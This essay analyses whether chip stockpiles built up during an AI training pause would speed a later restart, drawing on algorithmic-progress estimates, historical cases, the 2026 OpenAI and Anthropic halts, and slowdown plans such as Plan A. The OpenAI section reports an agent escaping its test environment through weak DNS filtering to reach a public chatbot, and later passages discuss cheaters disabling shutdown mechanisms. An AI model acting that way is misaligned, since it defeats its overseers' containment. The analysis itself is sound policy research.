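The sixfold rate could be too high for this purpose. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared their performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a freeze would remove 31% of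 a three-year jump. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations and left out whatever the leading companies had kept secret, so 1.9 is probably a low estimate for those companies.

If most of the gains came from data, developers could keep collecting and filtering better text during a pause, since that doesn't require large training runs. Lorica reports a similar concern from Kaplan's post, that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning and that they could use the wait to look for better training methods.

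Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call the result an algorithmic overhang, meaning improvements that a company has discovered but not yet used. Their paper for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, is *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, and it examines a limit on how low a model's pretraining loss may go. They argue that once a company was free of the limit, growth could be fast enough to bring the company back close to the original trend. Someone could also leak or steal the unused methods while the limit is in force. A description of a training method is much easier to steal than a warehouse of chips, and a limit on chip production would not stop the method from spreading.

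### Whether finding algorithms takes chips

A production cap would have a larger effect than these figures suggest if researchers need chips to discover better algorithms. Kaplan attributes most of the recent progress to algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because a company can use little computing power on the final training run and a great deal on the experiments that show how to do it well. OpenAI's spending in 2024 followed this pattern.

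Tadepalli explains that researchers come up with ideas and chips run the tests that show which ideas work, so extra chips are of little use without ideas worth testing, and vice versa. Tadepalli applied this reasoning to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributes 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. After Tadepalli accounted for the extra research compute that Anthropic would have wanted alongside its more productive staff, AI's share fell below half.

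Both shares are uncertain. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli's calculation also depends on an assumption about how Anthropic would respond if its researchers became more productive. Still, the calculation makes it harder to assume that algorithmic progress would continue regardless of the number of chips.

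Greenblatt's exponent gives a rough estimate of how much a production cap would slow algorithmic progress. Suppose algorithms would improve sixfold a year if chip output stayed on trend, and that the speed of discovery is proportional to the compute stock to the power of 0.45. Freezing chip output would then reduce the algorithmic gains of a three-year pause by about a quarter, measured in orders of magnitude. Together with the smaller chip stockpile, this would reduce the total jump by about 35%, twice as much as if discovery did not depend on chips.

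| Algorithmic progress during a three-year pause | Share of the jump that a freeze removes |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Sixfold a year on trend, slower with fewer chips | 35% |
| 1.9-fold a year, whatever happens to chips | 31% |
| Sixfold a year, whatever happens to chips | 18% |

The top row describes a pause that limits training runs and also stops research into better methods. Stopping that research would make the jump much smaller, and a chip cap would prevent a larger share of what remained. The other rows describe a pause that limits only training runs. In those cases, a freeze on chip output would leave roughly two-thirds or more of the jump.

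Some algorithms also improve efficiency more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A design called a mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each token, might make a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Researchers limited to small experiments could easily dismiss such a design. If they kept it, most of the benefit would arrive only when someone trained with many more chips. A production cap would then hold back some of the gains that the table credits to algorithms.

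Davidson accepts that this effect exists but thinks it does little to weaken the case for a rapid takeoff driven by software alone. Companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, so the scale of their training runs changes little between measurements. This argument would not apply well to a long pause, in which researchers might go years without testing their methods at the scale where they would eventually use them.

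A cap might also lead researchers to look for methods that get more out of a fixed number of chips. AI Impacts doubts that this would matter much. It suspects that companies' researchers cannot easily switch from making runs larger to improving algorithms, and asks why a company would have been making less algorithmic progress than it could. That objection is reasonable for small improvements, which companies already pursue, but less convincing for riskier ideas that would take years to produce results, because a company whose compute more than doubles every year has little reason to wait for them.

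In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting AI companies to using 15% of their compute to improve capabilities from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. This forecast assumes that chips matter for research. By Gan's rule, a company that cut its research share from 50% to 15% would work at 55% of its former speed. Both figures are judgements about how research works, and nobody has yet tested them by taking chips away from a leading developer.

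### When a faster restart adds risk

In Gan's model, a faster restart can be safer, contrary to what most people who worry about a stockpile assume. This is because the model divides the danger of losing control of AI into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from keeping a model in use. It is higher for more capable models and adds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model before anyone knows how it will behave. It depends on how much capability the developer gains, not how quickly.

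To isolate the effect of growing compute, Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing. A developer that pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period is then exposed to a fairly weak model for an extra year, which adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards). After the pause, it has more chips and so moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.201. The total probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%.

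A later pause is worse because the model in use during the pause is more dangerous. In this example, a 12-month pause lowers risk only if it starts before month 12.8. A pause would also raise risk if a month at any capability level carried the same risk, because the developer would take longer to finish and be exposed for more months.

A production cap would work against safety in this case. The benefit comes entirely from having more chips after the pause, so if the stock did not grow, waiting a year would only add exposure to risk.

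The result depends on step hazard staying the same at any speed. Gan acknowledges this and cites *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2026) for the alternative. If the danger per month rose more than in proportion to speed, faster catch-up could add risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. The AI Futures Project warns of a very fast takeoff if an international agreement kept a lot of computing power idle and then ended.

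Speed is likely to matter because testing a model takes time, and a developer moving four times as fast has a quarter as long to notice a problem before training the next model. If, for illustration, the monthly step hazard rose with the square of speed, a developer restarting at 3.95 times its former research speed would face 3.95 times as much step hazard for each unit of capability gained. Under the same assumption, a production cap that froze chip output would lower that multiple to 1.94, removing a large part of the added danger.

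Safety research changes the risk far more than either effect does. Gan also models a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its research chips to safety work. If the developer then repeats its original path at the original pace, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. In a similar case, the pause starts six weeks later and the developer goes back to using half of its chips for research, and the probability falls to 20%. Extra chips help when the developer keeps to the original pace, because it can repeat its old path with a small share of its compute and use more of the rest for safety. With no growth in compute, safety knowledge would build up about 20% more slowly during that repeat, even if the developer put all its spare chips into safety. The loss is small because the model assumes steeply diminishing returns to adding chips to safety work.

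These percentages are based on judgement rather than measurement. Gan took the 18-month takeoff period, the 75% probability of catastrophe and the effect of a year's safety work from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Other forecasters give much lower probabilities. Gan cites a 2022 forecast by the group Samotsvety that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the early pause without useful safety research would lower it by about 3 percentage points instead of 5, but the date after which a pause raises risk would stay the same. With a 36-month takeoff period, the pause lowers risk by only 2.3 points, and it can start as late as month 30 without raising risk.

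A pause may still be worthwhile even if a fast restart adds danger. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained beforehand.

Growth in compute could also undermine a pause before it ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that have agreed to stop, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. If it resumes after 24 months of growth in compute, it needs only 5.74 months, which leaves the leader much less time to discover the breach and respond. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive for the agreement to hold once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

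A production cap would help a great deal here. Without one, by the square-root rule, the follower's research would be about three times as fast at month 18.9 as at the start. If both countries had frozen chip output on the first day, reaching that speed would take more than five and a half years. The calculation assumes that neither country is secretly making chips, and it uses Gan's assumed monitoring costs. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not hold even on the first day, with or without a cap.

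## What past interruptions show about catching up

Models of AI progress do not settle how far developers would catch up after a pause, because the results depend on untested assumptions. Past interruptions offer some evidence of a different kind. In 2023 AI Impacts searched for other technologies whose progress had stopped for a while and then sped up, and found one near match. OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted their own training in 2026, which adds two cases from AI itself, though both interruptions were short and partial.

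### Several hundred graphs and a jet-powered car

AI Impacts looked for cases where something outside a technology, such as a war or a law, halted its progress while an input it depends on heavily kept improving. Engines are such an input for cars, and chips are for AI. After the interruption, progress had to run faster than before until it returned to the old trend. The cause had to come from outside because engineers can also stall on a hard problem and surge ahead once they solve it, which doesn't show what happens when a law stops them and later lets them resume.

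AI Impacts searched the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track a technology's cost and the quantity produced. It also searched 21 case studies from its own earlier work on sudden jumps in technology. Together the two collections supplied several hundred graphs. AI Impacts also considered technologies that governments had banned and then fully legalised.

The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily from 1920 to 1939, when the Second World War stopped record attempts. Drivers set no new record until 1947 and made little progress before 1963. Then a jet-powered car took the record, and over the next two years speeds rose very quickly, almost back to the prewar trend. The key input, the engine, had improved during the interruption because the war gave engineers a reason to develop jet engines for aircraft. But the surge was soon followed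 by another long pause.

The long delay weakens this example, since the surge began in 1963, 18 years after the war ended. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958, and somebody then had to design a car around one. AI Impacts suspects that a more important technology would have adopted a comparable advance sooner, since even the most expensive record cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. A developer leaving a training pause would wait much less, since it could switch chips from serving customers to training without redesigning anything.

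Two other graphs had the shape that an interruption followed by catching up would produce, but neither involved an outside interruption. The capacity of optical fibres stalled because one generation of the technology needed three separate advances at once, where earlier generations had needed one, and then returned to its trend. The energy of particle accelerators rose in steps as physicists exhausted one design and moved to the next.

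Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, did come from outside. Industrial methods improved a great deal in those years and distillers abroad kept working, so the price of alcohol might have dropped suddenly when the ban ended. AI Impacts could not find comparable prices from before and after, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a collapse in price. This is weak evidence, since the ban ended during the Great Depression, when people had less to spend.

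AI Impacts therefore concluded that technologies do not typically develop an overhang, and that AI would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one. One reader questioned such a flat no, since the land speed record seemed to fit the pattern, and would have preferred a summary like "0 matched, 1 barely".

The search covered hundreds of graphs, but it was less decisive than that number suggests. A graph can count against catch-up growth only if something external stopped the technology while its main input kept improving, and most of the graphs show technologies that nobody ever stopped. The evidence comes from a handful of interruptions, one of which led to a partial and short-lived recovery. These are enough to reject the idea that catching up is automatic, but far too few to show how often it happens.

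### Why a ban might leave nothing to catch up with

AI Impacts also gave reasons why overhangs might be rare, which may be more useful than the count. One is that the end of a ban seldom restores the earlier rules in full. The coalition that passed the ban still exists when the ban comes up for renewal, while the industry that opposed it has lost money and influence. When a ban does end, the rules that replace it are often stricter than those before it. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar the next year replaced the halt with guidelines, and researchers in the field still face more restrictions than they did before 1974.

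The evidence on whether policies last is mixed, however. AI Impacts cites work by Zach Freitas-Groff on policies that narrowly won or lost state referendums. The chance that such a policy was still in force fell to about 40% within a few decades and then levelled off. A two- or three-year treaty pause could also end faster than an ordinary regulation, because any large signatory can leave.

Another reason is that emerging technologies depend on the promise of future profits. Even a temporary ban gives investors and students a reason to go elsewhere. Investors may return quickly when it ends, but people who have built careers in other fields will not.

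Nuclear power shows how much an industry can lose this way. American plants were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates argue that looser rules could cut construction costs roughly tenfold, to their 1960s level. Nobody expects a return to the old trend, which by now would have made plants about a million times cheaper. One commenter nevertheless saw nuclear power as a clear case of an overhang, because engineers have developed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. If the rules were relaxed, the commenter expected growth to be slow while the industry rebuilt its workforce and suppliers, and then to speed up.

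Both readings could be right. Written reactor designs survive decades of neglect, but skilled welders and specialised factories do not. The difference matters for a chip stockpile because chips already delivered would survive a pause of a few years, whatever investors then thought of AI, while further deliveries from the factories would depend on continued orders.

### The American navy after the treaties

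A commenter on the study suggested a case that AI Impacts had not examined, the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. The great naval powers agreed there to almost stop building battleships and to limit the size and guns of any they did build. The limits ended in 1936. In the years that followed, the United States built ten battleships and 141 aircraft carriers, most of them small escort carriers.

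AI Impacts then looked up the total tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. The figures appear to show catch-up growth for the US navy after the interwar years and perhaps for Italy's, but not for any other great power's. American tonnage rose from about 2.0 million in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945, a 5.8-fold increase.

A naval-history blogger who writes as Bean persuaded AI Impacts not to trust these data. The data mix warships with supply vessels and active ships with those in reserve. They also misdate the retirement of the last battleship and the arrival of the first nuclear submarine, and some totals seem off by a factor of ten. No available dataset for the period appears accurate even to within a factor of two.

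The commenter replied that total tonnage was the wrong measure because carriers decided the Pacific war, and that aircraft were the input that had kept improving while the treaties held ship numbers down. The United States began the war with seven full-size carriers and one escort carrier. Counting an escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-size one, the commenter put the prewar fleet at 7.3 and the wartime additions at 61.2, or 8.4 times as many. Other readers objected that carriers were vulnerable and that their aircraft sank only two battleships at sea during the war.

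Why the navy built so many carriers matters more than how good they were. AI Impacts argues that a navy's size mostly reflects the share of national income a country chooses to spend on it. Another commenter doubted that, without the war, the United States would have had more than 30 full-size carriers in 1945, whether or not there had been treaties. The timing supports them. If the treaties had been holding back a large number of ships, the growth should have started in 1936, but most of it came after 1940. Even at full mobilisation, the recorded tonnage grew by about 42% a year, whereas the world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown about 160% in a year.

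The naval treaties resemble a production cap more than a training pause, since they limited the ships themselves and not what navies did with them. They are a fairly discouraging precedent for a cap. American designers got better performance out of each permitted ton, Britain exploited a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan left. A cap on the number of chips would immediately encourage designers to get more performance out of each chip. The treaties did keep the stock of battleships down for over a decade, though, and the later surge required years of new construction, whereas developers leaving a pause without a production cap would already have their chips.

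### Is AI held back by chips?

A reader of AI Impacts' blog raised the main objection to this comparison. Most technologies advance as fast as research allows, so nothing useful builds up when research stops. AI progress may instead be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. If so, the history of other technologies would be a poor guide to AI.

Another commenter made a similar but more general argument that every technology has plenty of some ingredients and too little of others, and that progress jumps when the scarcest one arrives. Nobody says there is an aluminium overhang for flying cars, because aluminium is not what they lack. A third commenter pointed to deep learning, where researchers have often beaten the best existing results soon after better hardware let them try new algorithms. This is evidence that extra chips help, but none of these advances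 followed an outside interruption, so they cannot show how a field performs when its researchers have gone years without large training runs.

AI Impacts' best reply is that a law that stopped AI progress would also weaken the market for the chips that were supposed to pile up. AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only one for Google's TPUs. Record-breaking cars, by contrast, made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so engine makers carried on regardless of what happened to the cars.

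wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, takes this much further. The essay, which opposes a pause, attributes AI progress to two forces: growing investment and Moore's law, the long-run tendency of chips to improve. Investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a collapse of funding that would be hard to reverse. After that, only Moore's law would remain.

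Even on those terms a stockpile would build up. If spending on chips stopped growing on the first day of a three-year pause, and each dollar continued to buy about 30% more computing power every year, the compute stock would still end about 5.2 times as large as it began, compared with almost 16 times on trend. If spending immediately fell by half and stayed there, the stock would end about 3.1 times as large, slightly below what a freeze on chip output would allow. Little or no stockpile would build up only if buyers abandoned most of their orders, which is unlikely while existing models still have paying users.

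If spending stayed flat, a freeze on output would remove only about a fifth of the three-year increase, measured in orders of magnitude, instead of half, and if spending were cut in half, the freeze would remove none of it.

### OpenAI's eleven days

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It stopped because an AI agent had escaped the limits of its test environment. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) explains that the agent was supposed to look up information but could not reach a search engine directly. It instead contacted a public chatbot by exploiting weak filtering in the system that translates website names into addresses. An automated monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

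The September halt was OpenAI's second in three months. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, OpenAI promised not to resume until it was confident in additional safeguards, and it expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

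The halt went further in some respects than the training pauses usually proposed, because it also covered evaluations and any internal use of the newest models with outside tools. But ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers ran as normal, so OpenAI still needed chips to serve its customers, as AI companies would in a general pause.

On the 2.5-fold trend, chip designers delivered about 1.1 million H100e worldwide in those eleven days. That is close to the total Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, but under 3% of the world's stock. If OpenAI's own computing power was still quadrupling every year, it grew by about 4% over the same period, too little for anyone to detect the effect on what OpenAI did next. At the pace OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen since February, it would drop by less than 0.005 in eleven days.

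OpenAI did not restart the training run in which the agent had escaped. According to 北京商报, it planned to begin a new run with more measures to keep the model to its assigned task. A developer that stops because something went wrong may have to discard work as well as wait, so an eleven-day halt can delay it by more than eleven days. Extra chips would help it repeat the lost run faster.

The restart also fits the pattern of Asilomar. Frontier training at OpenAI now runs without live internet access, and a model must pass a review before staff can use it and another before release. The company acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. If a general pause ended the same way, developers would have more chips but would need more time for each step, so estimates of the speed-up based on chip counts alone would be too high.

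### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported the announcement on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the key passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. In the essay, Amodei argues for slowing AI development but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

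Anthropic continued its other research, including work on the training stages that follow pretraining. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computing power for their later training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a sacrifice. If the first commenter's suspicion is right, the true delay could be less than six weeks.

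At the current rate, the world's stock of AI chips grows by about 11% in six weeks, or some 5 million H100e. That is roughly as much as Google owned at the end of 2025. If Anthropic receives the same share of new chips as it had of running chips a year ago, about 7%, it would get 350,000 H100e. Its spending on computing has been growing faster than the world's chip stock, so a 17% gain in its own computing power is also plausible.

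A production cap would make almost no difference over such a short time. If governments had frozen output on the day the delay began, the stock would have grown by 10.6% instead of 11.1%.

The extra chips also wouldn't let Anthropic recover quickly if it had stopped all research. Under the square-root rule from Gan's model, 11% more computing power makes research about 5% faster. At that rate, and with the stock still growing 2.5-fold a year, a developer would need about a year and a half to make up three of the six lost weeks. Catching up after a short halt is slow because few chips have accumulated, and no one could detect such a gradual recovery in a year when the pace of progress changed several-fold.

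Yet the AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's delay to set back dangerous capabilities by far less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of only two to three days. This estimate comes from running the delay through the group's model of AI progress, assuming that research continues while pretraining waits. Lifland and colleagues think the model slightly underestimates the setback. Even so, it implies that Anthropic would avoid more than nine-tenths of the lost time, and new chips can explain very little of that.

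Continued research is a better explanation. Researchers can use the six weeks to find improvements for the next pretraining run and to make existing models more capable through reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. If so, the date of the next pretraining run hardly limits progress.

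The AI Futures Project also estimates a modest effect for a different measure. Anthropic has also agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept to this wait throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A two-week wait has a larger effect than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model and slows the research itself. The effect is still modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

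None of these figures has been observed. The two to three days come from a model built on assumptions about how research, chips and existing AI contribute to progress, so citing them as evidence that developers catch up after a pause would be circular. Anthropic's delay is still under way, and even when it ends, outsiders won't be able to tell when the next model would otherwise have appeared. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks can matter that much to Anthropic's place in the race even if dangerous capabilities arrive only days later, since rivals keep training in the meantime.

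Those rivals are the main reason not to extrapolate from either halt to a general pause. While OpenAI was stopped, its competitors still wanted chips, investors still expected better models, and engineers could leave for other AI companies. The halt was also too short for staff to lose their skills. A general pause lasting two years could change all of this at once. Chip orders would respond slowly, because companies have already committed to the sites now under construction. A buyer who lost faith in AI on the day Anthropic began its delay would probably still be installing new chips when the delay ended.

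## What published slowdown plans would do to the stockpile

Few new chips would arrive during a halt of a few weeks, but a plan to slow AI for years has to cover the chips made in the meantime. Detailed plans differ widely on this. Some would build computing power faster than companies do today and put it under international guard. Others would cut off the supply of chips, and still others would leave the supply alone but restrict what companies may use the chips for.

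### Plan A would build the stockpile deliberately

The most detailed plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. *AI 2040* calls this proposal Plan A. Its authors recommend the plan but don't expect it to happen. They individually put the chance at 3% to 15%, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*.

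Under Plan A, companies have to publish their AI research, and an international consortium decides which algorithms are too dangerous to use. Most progress then comes from adding chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, quotes the growth rates from one of the scenario's supplements. The compute stock grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, which is fivefold a year, and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. Over the first three years:

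stock multiple = 10^(0.7 × 3) ≈ 126

That is eight times the multiple of 15.6 that an unconstrained pause would reach on today's trend. By 2040, the stock would be about 10,000 times its 2030 size, using the middle of the later range.

Growth on this scale depends on AI and robots building the factories and power stations. In a LessWrong discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project put the stock at about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, below the 316 million that today's trend would produce. Even if that stock grew no further before 2030, multiplying it by 126 would give 25 billion H100e. Running that many would take around 3 terawatts, close to the world's present electricity use, even if chips kept getting 40% more energy-efficient every year. One commenter doubted that grid connections, memory and factories could keep up. The reply was that these bottlenecks are real but not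 severe enough to prevent the growth. Readers who doubt that can treat 126 as a ceiling.

The authors want so many chips because they think running larger models is a safer way to make AI more capable than finding cleverer algorithms. Larger models can keep reasoning in text that people can read. Some of the more efficient designs would instead reason in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that nobody can read.

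Extra chips would also leave secret projects further behind. In the scenario's branch about a covert Chinese project, the project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, or 0.25% of the stock at the start of 2029. Such a project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence if most progress requires chips, though it could steal algorithms if most progress comes from them.

### How fast a takeoff could go if the deal ended

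Davidson objects that the chips would still exist if the deal failed. The "dry tinder" of the title is computing power that could drive an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, producing systems that improve it even faster. Davidson cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an explosion about five times as fast. After three years of Plan A, it would be about 25 times as fast, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks. By 2040, it would take about a day.

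In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's authors, gives a similar figure for a cut in compute. He estimates that cutting research compute tenfold would make takeoff six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The table applies both estimates and the square-root rule from Gan's model to the stock after three years.

| Effect of ten times as much computing power | Plan A | Output on trend | Output frozen |
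|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times as fast (square root) | 11 | 3.95 | 1.94 |
| 5 times as fast (Davidson) | 29 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| 6 times as fast (Larsen) | 43 | 8.5 | 2.8 |

Larsen's interval gives a range of 14 to 79 for Plan A. These rules probably fail at the extreme end. A one-day takeoff would need every training run and experiment to finish within hours, and some have steps that must happen in order, however many chips are available. But even a takeoff of a few weeks would be too fast for most governments to respond to.

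Under Plan A, banned algorithms would accumulate along with chips. Companies must publish their research, so anyone who broke the deal could immediately use all the algorithms the consortium had banned. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try this, because the plan spreads chips more widely. The United States' share of the world's computing power falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%.

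How much this objection should count against Plan A depends on what would have happened without the plan. Davidson accepts that if an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't do much more harm. The objection is much stronger if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, because then the stockpile would create the danger.

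Larsen acknowledges that chips kept out of capabilities research "could be quickly redirected" if the rules broke down, and suggests working out a version of Plan A that limits computing power instead of algorithms. That version would also be easier to enforce.

### Guarding the chips instead of limiting them

Plan A would control the stockpile. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains how in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would take joint control of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. They would trace existing chips through sales records and power use, and Plan A estimates that they would find 98.5%. The chips would then go to licensed data centres that each side could audit. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years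 to prepare.

Because auditing can reveal a breach but can't stop one, the plan puts each country's chips where the other can destroy them. Nearly all American data centres would move to Mongolia, within China's reach, and China's would move to Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If either country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres.

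Countries would keep as many chips in "cold storage", out of the other side's reach, as they had before the deal. If the destruction worked, the stock would fall back to roughly its starting level. If it failed, all the new chips would be available. A freeze on output would leave the stock at 3.7 times its starting level in either case.

In a rough comparison, a freeze leaves an overhang of 0.57 orders of magnitude, while Plan A leaves about 0 if the destruction works and 2.1 if it fails. Plan A leaves the smaller overhang on average only if the destruction works in at least 73% of collapses. Averaging orders of magnitude probably makes Plan A look better than it should, because a takeoff 40 times as fast could be much more than twice as dangerous as one six times as fast.

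Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that the threat of destroying a cheating country's data centres would reliably enforce Plan A. If a takeoff lasted only a week or two, taking even a few days to detect the breach could make the response too late. The cheating country could copy its models to a safe place before the missiles arrived, and could secretly have disabled the shutdown mechanism. The other country might also be unwilling to strike, because the fear of retaliation that prevents a first strike in nuclear deterrence would here discourage the punishment. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own.

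Destruction would also be enormously expensive. Destroying data centres achieves little if the factories survive to make more chips, so the factories would have to be destroyed as well, along with the robots that could rebuild them. By the mid-2030s, that could be most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls, which cost it far less than this would. The proposed remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval, but governments might find that harder to accept than the original deal.

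*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to make computing power visible and destructible but has no procedures for making decisions. Those procedures would matter most in a dispute over cheating, when the two governments might have only days to agree on what the evidence showed.

Friedman reports the authors' own estimate of a 48% chance that the deal would end or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the chance would be about 18% in the first three. Alexander argues for making good use of the time under a deal because arms agreements tend not to last. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, was in trouble by 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. The risk of collapse is also a reason not to store up chips, because the stock would keep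 growing for as long as the deal held.

### Plan A*: restrict the chips and let algorithms advance

One contributor to the scenario prefers to restrict chips, an alternative they call Plan A*. They work at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. Plan A* would keep much of Plan A, but governments would heavily restrict the supply of computing power and let algorithms improve at whatever pace that allowed. The contributor thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years on its own "in many" cases, but does not say how many chips could be made.

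Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario with Larsen, puts his median date for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. Stretching the two years until then to 15 would require slowing progress to less than a seventh of its expected speed. If governments froze chip output at today's level, developers would have 45% as many chips at the end of 2028 as on the current trend, and by Larsen's estimate research would then be about 1.9 times slower. Stopping production completely would leave them with 16% as many and make research about four times slower.

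Neither would gain anything close to 15 years, at least at first. Larsen's estimate may understate the slowdown, since it assumes that a developer with fewer chips never has to train a model from scratch. Improvements would also become harder to find once researchers had made the easy ones. But a government that wanted to be confident of gaining 15 years would probably have to take existing chips away from research as well as restrict new ones.

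Over such a long period the stock levels off, at 4.6 times today's level if output is frozen and chips last five years. To keep it at today's level, governments would have to hold output to 22% of the present rate:

0.22 × 0.92 × 5 ≈ 1

Several people in the LessWrong discussion thought chips would be easier to control than ideas. Chips, factories and the machines inside them are physical objects that inspectors can count. One commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about training data. The company's models seem subtly smarter, and American regulators spend months working out what happened while other companies copy the method. The commenter doubted that regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

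Davidson also leans towards first banning new chips and chip factories, then raising capabilities slowly through software, mainly because a ban is easier to reverse than a large stockpile. A government that later needed more chips could lift the ban, though building them would take time, whereas undoing a stockpile would mean destroying something extremely valuable. Davidson isn't sure software is the safer route, however, because it leads sooner to models whose reasoning nobody can read.

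Software also leaks, so to keep covert projects from using it, Davidson suggests favouring algorithms that only work well at large scale, or tailoring them so closely to the legal projects' hardware that they run badly on anything else. It isn't clear that researchers could do either reliably.

Larsen's list of ideas that deserve a full scenario includes "GPU arms control", in which countries would agree to limit either their stock of chips or the flow of new ones. This is the closest option to a plain production cap in the AI Futures Project's writing, but nobody has yet worked it out in as much detail as Plan A.

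### Plan S: halt AI for decades

In AI 2040, Plan S is an indefinite halt to frontier AI progress. Its versions differ on what must happen before progress resumes, such as a breakthrough in safety research or a reliable lie detector. Larsen and Dean cite as one version a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The full text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The drafters want to postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they say could take decades. Governments would limit the scale of training and verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them.

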